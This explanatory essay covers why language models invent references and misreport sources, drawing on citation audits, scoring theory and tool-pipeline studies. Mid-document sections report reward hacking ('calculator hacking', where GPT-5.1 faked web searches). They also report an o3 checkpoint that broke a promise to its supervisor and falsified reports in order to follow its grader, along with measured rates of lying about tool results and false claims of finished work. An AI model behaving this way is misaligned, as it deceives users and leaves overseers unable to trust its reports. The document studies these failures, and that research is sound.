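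By Naser's main measure, the share of unverified references ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o-mini (45.3 per cent), but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5 (48.8 per cent). In the two families where Naser could compare models of different sizes, the larger one made fewer errors.

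The rate also varied by subject. It was 26.6 per cent for language technology and AI, where much of the work is free online, and 50.1 per cent for structural engineering, where most work appears in subscription journals. Requests for "recent and influential" work produced unverified references at a rate of 74.1 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for "seminal and foundational" work. The rate was higher for recent work in all ten models. Both figures exceed the audit's average of about 42 per cent, so this comparison presumably covers only some of the prompts.

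Naser also put the same questions to the models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication. The request does seem necessary for fabrication in these tests, but this does not explain why the models give false references instead of fewer real ones.

Xu and colleagues tested thirteen models released between December 2024 and September 2025, all now at least a year old. They collected 331,809 usable references across forty areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23 per cent for DeepSeek to 94.93 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 21.84 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.92 per cent for GPT-5. The researchers checked 400 of the references their software had rejected and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

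The rates again depended on subject and date. Across all thirteen models, 28.8 per cent of references on computation and language were invalid, compared with 80.2 per cent on digital libraries. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6 per cent were invalid, compared with 98.75 per cent of those dated 2025. A model's training data contains few discussions of papers published shortly before training ended, and none of papers published afterwards.

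Xu and colleagues repeated the test with both web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The average rate rose from 52.7 to 54.8 per cent. Nine of the thirteen models changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got worse by 16.4 points, while ERNIE improved by 7.7.

This is weak evidence that search doesn't help. Xu and colleagues used settings offered by an intermediary service, and they warn that these may not have activated the developers' own search tools. They also switched on search and reasoning together, so they could not separate their effects. In the July 2026 test by Liu and colleagues, medical chatbots with web search very rarely cited a publication that did not exist. That test also covered a different subject and used different models, so search may not explain the whole difference.

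### Why the rates differ so much

Two models appear in both audits, and their results show how little a single percentage means.

| Model | Naser, strict match | Naser, looser match | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |

Llama does slightly better than DeepSeek in one column and more than three times worse in another. Part of the difference comes from the rules for deciding whether a reference is real. Naser's program gives each reference a score out of 100:

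score = 60 × (title similarity) + 20 × (author overlap) + 20 × (year agreement).

Title similarity is the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. A reference passes the strict measure if it scores at least 80, and the looser one if it scores at least 65.

Suppose the invented paper "Harbour Noise and Homing Errors in Pigeons" were real, and a model cited it as "Port Noise and Navigation Failure in Homing Pigeons" with the correct authors and year. The titles share five of ten distinct words, so the similarity is 0.5 and the score is 30 + 20 + 20 = 70. The reference counts as false under the strict measure but real under the looser one. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, letter by letter, and require a similarity of 90 per cent, so they would reject it.

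If the model instead gave the exact title with the wrong authors and year, the reference would score 60. Naser would count it as false on both measures, but Xu and colleagues would count it as valid.

The choice of threshold changes Naser's overall result more than any difference between subjects does. Under the strict measure, 41.7 per cent of all 69,557 references count as false, compared with 17.4 per cent under the looser one. If only references that resembled no known publication counted, the figure would be about 2.5 per cent. The strict figures seem more likely to overstate hallucination than to understate it, although Naser describes them as conservative estimates. A model with web search checked 75 references that only the looser measure accepted and found 71 of them to be genuine.

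Niimi's results also depend on how a false reference is defined. GPT-4.1 gave false references 17 per cent of the time if only those that match no real paper count, and 85 per cent of the time if those with any wrong detail count too.

Prompts differ too. Xu and colleagues told the models to supply exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, with no explanations or apologies, so a model that could recall only six suitable papers could not stop there without breaking the instructions. The choice between 10, 20 and 30 made no consistent difference, but every prompt required a fixed number, so they present their rates as a controlled baseline, not as an estimate for ordinary use.

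A model that can choose how many references to give can lower its error rate by giving fewer. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references and DeepSeek gave 8,471 in response to the same prompts. GPT-5-mini had a much lower error rate, but DeepSeek supplied almost twice as many verified references, 6,023 compared with 3,149. GPT-5-mini also tended to cite famous papers. Half of its verified references had more than 1,000 citations, and such papers are easier for a model to recall but less useful to a researcher who already knows the field.

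### False references in published research

Some false references end up in published papers. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Their software compared citations with publication databases and flagged 2,950 papers for checking by hand. They confirmed at least one false citation in 295 of these.

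The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28 per cent) to 275 in 2025 (2.59 per cent). More than half of all the cases came from EMNLP 2025, where 3.7 per cent of papers had at least one such citation. Sakai and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, partly because they mainly checked citations to the field's own conferences and to preprints. However, they also count citations that resemble a real paper but have at least two important details wrong, so some of the 295 papers contain corrupted references and no fabricated ones.

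The 100 citations from NeurIPS 2025 came from 53 papers, about 1 per cent of those accepted. GPTZero, which sells software to detect AI-written text and false citations, found them by scanning 4,841 papers, and its staff checked the results. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) then sorted them by type. Besides the 66 total fabrications and 27 partial corruptions, there were four citations whose main fault was an identifier that led to a different paper. Two contained unfinished text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname". The last had a plausible title and possibly a real author, but no such article exists.

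Each of the 53 papers had passed review by three to five experts. Forty-nine had only one or two false citations, while one had thirteen. A few of the false citations should have been easy to notice, such as one to an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe".

The classification has weaknesses. Ansari classified the citations alone, and the boundary between fabrication and corruption is often unclear. Ansari defines a total fabrication as having nothing in common with any real work, but some citations in this group include a working identifier for a real, unrelated paper. Ansari also calls the fact that every citation combined at least two types of failure a critical finding, but the method almost guaranteed this result by assigning each citation a primary and a secondary type.

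Ansari concludes from the 66 per cent that models usually invent references outright. Naser concludes instead that they mostly distort real ones, because only 6 per cent of the unverified references in that audit resembled no known publication. The difference in methods probably explains much of the disagreement. GPTZero looks for citations that it cannot find anywhere, so it may not list a slightly distorted reference. Naser compares each reference with the closest record in three large databases. An invented reference scores 50 if its title shares half its words with a real title from the same year, even if none of the authors match, and Naser classes a reference with that score as a corrupted version of the real paper. The true proportion of outright inventions may well lie between the two figures.

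False citations existed before chatbots. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. They found 739 invalid citations in 604 papers; 603 of the citations were untraceable and the rest had serious errors in their details. From 2020 to 2024, the share of affected papers averaged 0.89 per cent and changed little from year to year, even though ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2025 it rose to 1.61 per cent, which is roughly 105 more papers than the earlier rate would have produced. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI agents that can draft whole sections with their references caused the rise, but they cannot establish this from their data.

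Some false citations come from the databases that researchers trust. Sixteen papers in the collection cited AugMix, a well-known method, under the wrong title. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in the citation that OpenReview, a website for conference submissions, generates for the AugMix paper. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 conference paper, which at least two published papers cite. They therefore argue that a false citation does not prove that an author used AI and should not lead to automatic punishment.

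Authors often do not check such entries. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5 per cent of the 94 researchers who responded admitted to copying reference data without checking it. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7 per cent did not check references thoroughly.

A model can also reproduce a false reference from its training data. Ansari found one of the false NeurIPS citations, to a supposed 2022 paper on estimating depth from images, in the first version of an earlier preprint. The preprint's authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it, but the NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it from there.

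## Why training rewards an answer over an admission

A model that composes a reference from likely parts could instead say that it doesn't know of a suitable work, but models often answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, argue that learning to predict text leaves a model with errors about rarely mentioned facts, and that the usual tests then reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

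One of their examples is a false reference. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama a third, from MIT in 2007. The correct title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", which Kalai wrote at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

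They also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Errors left by learning to predict text

Kalai and colleagues start from a simpler task than writing, which is sorting statements into true and false. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test as it stands, because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above a certain cut-off count as true and the rest as false. A model that often fails at this sorting must also write false statements, and Kalai and colleagues prove how often:

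writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid responses to a question, and E is the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. It is the difference between the share of real statements that lie above the cut-off and the share of the model's own statements that do. Training to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

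If the training data never mentions someone's birthday, a model can only sort the possible dates by chance. Its sorting error rate is then about one half, and the formula gives a writing error rate close to 1, which means almost every date it writes for that person will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from Alan Turing. A naturalist who has seen many species only once can expect to meet many new ones, and a text collection that mentions many birthdays only once has probably missed many others. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their first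 example of false information from language models was references to nonexistent articles.

The figure of 20 per cent holds only for very large collections. The full theorem subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the correction is about 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed error rate falls to roughly 8 per cent. With a hundred million, the guaranteed error rate is about 18 per cent. Both rates assume perfect calibration.

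The theorem fits page numbers better than journals. It assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the rest, which is nearly true of page numbers, but a title narrows down where an article could have appeared. The theorem also gives only a minimum error rate, and the rarity of a fact cannot explain why GPT-4.1, in Niimi's experiment, got details wrong even for papers with thousands of citations.

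Kalai and colleagues name other causes of error. A model may be poorly suited to a task, as when DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A later DeepSeek model that spelled the word letter by letter before answering reliably found one. The error may also be in the training data, as with the false reference that Ansari traced to an early version of a preprint.

Kalai and colleagues dispute the conclusion, reached by several writers, that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem applies only to models that closely imitate the distribution of their training text, and later training can move a model away from that distribution. The remaining question is why later training has not taught models to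 abstain more often.

### How scoring makes guessing pay

Developers refine a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model towards those that score well. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Developers and outsiders also compare finished models on public tests.

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20 per cent sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points for giving it and none for abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure.

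Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, covering subjects from university science to software repair. Nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score below a "fair" answer containing invented facts. Three of the nine also use a language model to grade answers, so a convincing wrong answer may occasionally pass as correct.

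They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question. The model gets one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than the threshold t, so a model gets the highest score by answering when p is above t and abstaining when it is below.

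| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 20% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from about 67 per cent confidence.

Under the same rule, a shorter answer can score better than a complete one. In the earlier illustration, a model got all five fields of a reference right about 59 per cent of the time, for an expected score of −0.64 at t = 0.75. If the grader accepts only the authors and title, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance of getting both right is 81 per cent and the expected score rises to +0.24. The model should then leave out the journal, year and identifier. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral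 calibration" for giving the most useful answer in which the model is at least t confident.

India's JEE entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used such penalties in tests made specifically for hallucination. The new proposal is to add them to the tests that developers already compete on, and to state the confidence threshold for answering in the question. Without a stated threshold, a model that often declines to answer and one that often guesses could each score best under different penalties, and developers would be unlikely to agree on which penalty is right.

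### Objections to the scoring argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that a good test for hallucination would not solve the problem unless the other tests also changed, because a model trained to pass it would lose points on nearly every other test whenever it abstained. By contrast, they say a single test can help remove a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word does not lower its scores on other tests.

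Another possible solution is to give the model a search engine. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but argue that right-or-wrong scoring still gives more points for a guess than for reporting the failure when a search doesn't produce a confident answer. The same argument applies directly to links that do not open.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concedes that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. Its mathematics treats a biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one that is entirely invented. A model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. And some mistakes depend on information missing from the prompt, as when a user asks about "phones" but means landlines.

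The first half of the argument rests on a proof, but the second has weaker support. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests favour guessing, but they did not train a model under different scoring to see whether it guessed less. They also do not show how closely the private rewards that companies use in training resemble the public tests. Some later training does help, as they cite evidence that methods based on human ratings have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers.

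The proposal has a further weakness when a document never reached the model. It scores whether an answer is correct, and a summary guessed from a title may well be correct. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of guessing a paper's main finding correctly, guessing still earns an average of +0.2 points at t = 0.75. A grader who checks only the finding would reward the summary even if it opens with "In this paper, the authors show", which implies that the model read the paper. To discourage that false claim, the grader would have to check separately whether the text was in the context.

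### Calculator hacking

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for appearing to do research. This led GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, to use its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and then behave as though it had performed a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes it as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

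OpenAI attributes the behavior to a bug in training that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. As a simplified example of how such a bug could work, suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and, by mistake, an extra 0.1 for any use of the browser. A model that can multiply 47 by 83 unaided gets one point for doing so, but 1.1 if it first enters the multiplication in the browser. Over many examples, training reinforces this unnecessary step. If the grader also gives higher scores to answers that seem well researched, training will reinforce presenting the calculation as a search.

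The answer to the multiplication may be correct, but the account of where it came from is false, as with a famous paper summarised from memory. Checking the answer would not expose this, and neither would checking only whether the browser had run, because it did run.

Calculator hacking continued after GPT-5.1. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports how often it occurred in later models. All the figures are the company's own. The paper mainly tests a way of forecasting how a new model will misbehave. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5 Thinking then searched the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, it checked the new model's real replies in the same way.

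Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. The actual rate was 35.2, or about one reply in 2,800. The previous model in the study, GPT-5.2, had a rate of 11.0, so the rate more than tripled, although the forecast had implied a large fall. The researchers finalized the forecast after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the results.

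This was the largest error among the 20 forecasts. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Several other categories are also relevant to false claims about sources:

| Category | Definition | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
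| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | Presents information as true although the model's written reasoning indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

All rates are per 100,000 turns. "Lying about tools" is the closest category to a false claim to have read a source, since it would include a summary attributed to a page that the browser had failed to open. That rate also more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and this time the forecast was nearly right. The rates are low for any single reply, about one in 480 for GPT-5.4, but they average over all kinds of conversation, including many in which the model had no tool result to misstate. The chance of a false claim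 when a page fails to open could be far higher.

The data exclude conversations with file attachments, because the software that Williams and colleagues used could not process them. The figures therefore do not measure how often ChatGPT falsely claims to have read an uploaded file. The data also exclude business accounts and people who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. A model labelled the cases, so some labels may be wrong.

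The simulation forecast better overall than its result for calculator hacking suggests. OpenAI gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. But across all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that it beat simply assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It did give the closer estimate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. They also report that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, though they ran that search afterwards, knowing that the behaviour existed.

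### Testing whether o3 followed its grader

Calculator hacking might be a narrow habit of opening the browser. But reinforcement learning could also teach a model more generally to infer what its grader rewards and act on that, even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray note about a "grader" that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

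The model was a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, which is a version saved partway through training. It came from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities, without any safety training. It is not the o3 that OpenAI released.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested these checkpoints in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They trained the model on invented memos, news articles and academic papers to give it beliefs about what the grader rewards. They did not use a note in the prompt because a capable model may recognise it as a test and give the answer it expects the testers to want.

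The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The preferences had to conflict because a model told only about the grader might assume that its developers want the same thing, and a change in its behaviour would then not be evidence of reward-seeking.

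Both copies then faced a programming task in which a supervisor required them to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool. They needed that tool to finish, so they had to break the promise or leave the task undone.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

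Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent before it had seen any of the invented documents, so telling it that the grader valued completion did not make it dishonest. Telling it that the grader valued honesty brought the rate down to 9 per cent. OpenAI's leadership supposedly opposed honesty in that version, so the late checkpoint was following the grader in both cases.

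Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and an imaginary European law. Its choices between the other three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear in some kinds of programming task and doubtful in others.

They checked their method on a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The grader's supposed preference for one way of writing code shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. The method worked less well on a model they had trained to please users. That model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, and they suspect that the training was only partly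 successful.

All the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The training on invented documents may also have changed the checkpoints in ways the researchers did not intend. But Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic, whose monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned a grader.

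The experiment did not involve summarising a document, supplying a reference or dealing with a page that failed to load, and the model could identify the tool it had promised not to use. Many false summaries may not require any belief about a grader, since ordinary text continuation can produce them. A direct test would give the two copies a broken link and compare how often each admitted that it had not read the page. If the copies behaved alike, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation for false claims of having read a source.

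### Lying, error or indifference to truth

People disagree about what to call these failures. Willison wrote his 2023 defence of the word "lie" after readers objected that a machine cannot intend to deceive. He considered "hallucinate" and "confabulate", a psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with something false that one believes, but both still suggest a human mind. He thought explanations of how the models work could come later. His favourite example of the problem was that a model can invent the contents of a web address.

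Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the term "bullshit" in a 2024 philosophy paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They took it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for its truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. The term fits the summary of the invented pigeon paper quite well, since the model would have written "48 birds" whether or not the number was right.

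"Bullshit" can seem to imply intent as much as "lie" does, since people who bullshit usually want to impress someone. In response, Hicks and his co-authors distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Even "indifference" may be too human a word for a program, but it does not require a plan to deceive.

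Some of the evidence suggests deception rather than simple error or indifference. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1-preview, an early model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, sometimes knowingly invented links when users asked for sources that it could not look up. Williams and colleagues counted similar cases as "fabricated facts" only when the model's reasoning indicated that the information was untrue. GPT-5.4 did this in about one reply in 310, although OpenAI had by then trained its GPT-5 models against deception. One of the o3 checkpoints that broke its promise had written beforehand, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs.

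Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model produced an answer, because the model can use information that never appears in the reasoning and does not always act as the reasoning would suggest. But when the reasoning includes a statement that a link is invented and the reply presents it as real, missing knowledge does not fully explain the falsehood. "Lie" is a reasonable word for that case, even if one doubts that a program has intentions. It fits the three invented dissertation titles less well, because nothing in those replies indicates that the models had identified the titles as false.

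## When the model can search and still misreports its sources

A search tool addresses the simplest cause of false summaries and references, the lack of any text to work from. But a model can search, open a real page and still cite it for something that isn't there. Several programs handle the text between the user's question and the finished citation, and each can lose or distort part of it.

### From the question to the search results

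A model that can search the web may still answer without searching. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models the same 1,000 questions. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. If two people ask different assistants the same question, one may therefore get an answer from memory and the other an answer from the web.

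Amani and colleagues also analysed 171,264 real conversations, donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80 per cent of the users' messages contained more than 20 terms, but almost all the search queries the models wrote contained fewer than 15. A query that short can easily leave out a condition that mattered to the user.

The search engine may also return a document that only resembles what the user wanted. For *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool presented a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, as one of his opinions. The researchers suspect that the search matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname.

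Search results often include a short excerpt from each page, and an excerpt can mislead by leaving out the context. In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. The description came from the court's account of the background. A model that received only that passage could easily make this mistake, but Magesh and colleagues could not see which passages the tool had given the model.

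### A paywalled paper, from fetch to citation

Suppose a user asks how much harbour noise delays homing pigeons, and the search finds the invented paper by Orrell and Vance. The model opens the link, and the fetch counts as a success, but the publisher's page contains only the abstract and an offer to sell the article. According to the abstract, birds released near a working port returned more slowly, but the figures for the delay are behind the paywall.

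The model then writes: "Orrell and Vance (2019) released 48 birds and found that harbour noise delayed their return by 23 per cent." The abstract supports the delay but neither of the numbers. The user asked for an amount and studies of this kind usually report one, so the model supplies a likely figure, just as it does when it summarises a page it never received. The answer links to the publisher's page, where a reader finds a real paper on the right subject and an abstract that seems to agree, but has to pay to check the numbers.

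Some fetches return none of the article. A website may send an automated visitor a login form, a cookie notice or a "page not found" message along with the code that normally signals success. The model then has text from the right address and no error code to show that the article is missing. If the search results included the article's title and an excerpt, the model can still write a plausible account of it. Amani and colleagues tracked queries, results and citations but not page fetches, so their data cannot show how often this happens.

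Cutting a document to fit a length limit causes a different error. If the fetching tool cuts off the end of a paper, the model might report the hypothesis in the introduction as the result.

The text passes through more steps in "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. These systems often divide the work among several agents, each driven by a model. Some condense web pages, others combine the results into notes, and another assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They sampled sentences from each agent in three open-source systems and checked each one against the text its agent had received.

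Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. Mistakes appeared in 0.9 per cent of the sentences in these summaries in a system called MS-Agent, and in 14.9 per cent in TrajectoryKit. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0 per cent of its sentences, and the agent that wrote research notes made them in 70.8 per cent. These figures include missing citations, but 79 per cent of the mistakes in the research notes were statements that the agent's material did not fully support. AI-Q also uses a much weaker model to write the notes than to assemble the report, so combining documents may not be the only cause.

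### Citations added after the answer

A model can answer from memory and then look through the retrieved documents for one that seems to agree, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls "post-rationalization". Readers tend to assume, wrongly in this case, that the answer came from the cited page. The paper examined Cohere's Command R+, which first wrote an answer without citations and then one with them. The model sometimes cited documents that merely happened to contain the words of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers took this as a sign of post-rationalization and suspect that the practice is common.

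Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether reinforcement learning reduces this misreporting. They compared one model with three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven pointed to a source the model had not used. The training did not lower this rate, and one agent did slightly worse than the original model. One would expect this from a reward that depends only on the answer.

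Adding citations after an answer is written can also leave the claims that most need checking without any. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may add citations in a second pass and leave out citations to cases that Westlaw marks as no longer good law.

Finally, a model may write a link from memory instead of copying it from the search results, and it can get the address wrong just as it can with a DOI. In the donated conversations, about 5.3 per cent of the links ChatGPT cited were absent from its search results, compared with 4.6 per cent for Claude, 0.4 per cent for Grok and zero for DeepSeek. Amani and colleagues attribute these links to the models' memory, though they acknowledge that this attribution is approximate.

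### Whether the link works and the source exists

Studies of citations measure three different things, and a citation can pass one test while failing another.

| Question | How to check | Result for the pigeon citation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link work? | Open it | Yes |
| Does the source exist? | Search catalogues and web archives | Yes |
| Does the source support the sentence? | Read the source | The abstract supports the delay but not the 48 birds or the 23 per cent |

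A dead link may have led to a real page that the website later moved or deleted. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* therefore looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as hallucinated only if the archive had no copy. The table gives the results for the six systems with the most links.

| System | Links checked | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
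|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced unarchived dead links almost three times as often in Google's deep research product as with ordinary search, so the system around a model matters as well as the model. Deep research does not always have this effect, since most of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research product led to pages that had once existed. Four other OpenAI models with search had smaller samples, of 296 to 402 links each. Between 5.4 and 8.8 per cent of their links were dead, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages.

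The same study put questions from 32 academic and professional fields to three newer or updated systems. Dead links made up 4.2 per cent of all links from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent from GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate reached 17.4 per cent in healthcare and medicine.

The archive test is imperfect because the Wayback Machine has not saved every page. Amani and colleagues used a similar test and classed 1 to 2 per cent of cited links as hallucinated, including some that the search engines had supplied and the model therefore cannot have invented. Those links may have led to deleted pages that the archive had missed, or the search engines' records may have been wrong.

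### Whether the source supports the sentence

A cited link is much more likely to work than to support the claim it is attached to. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC had 14 models write research reports with web search. Their software opened every cited page, and they used a language model to check whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence that cited it. The table covers the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

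| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
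| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models sometimes scored lower on support than older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5. The three open models in the study produced a report with citations for only 17 to 40 per cent of the questions.

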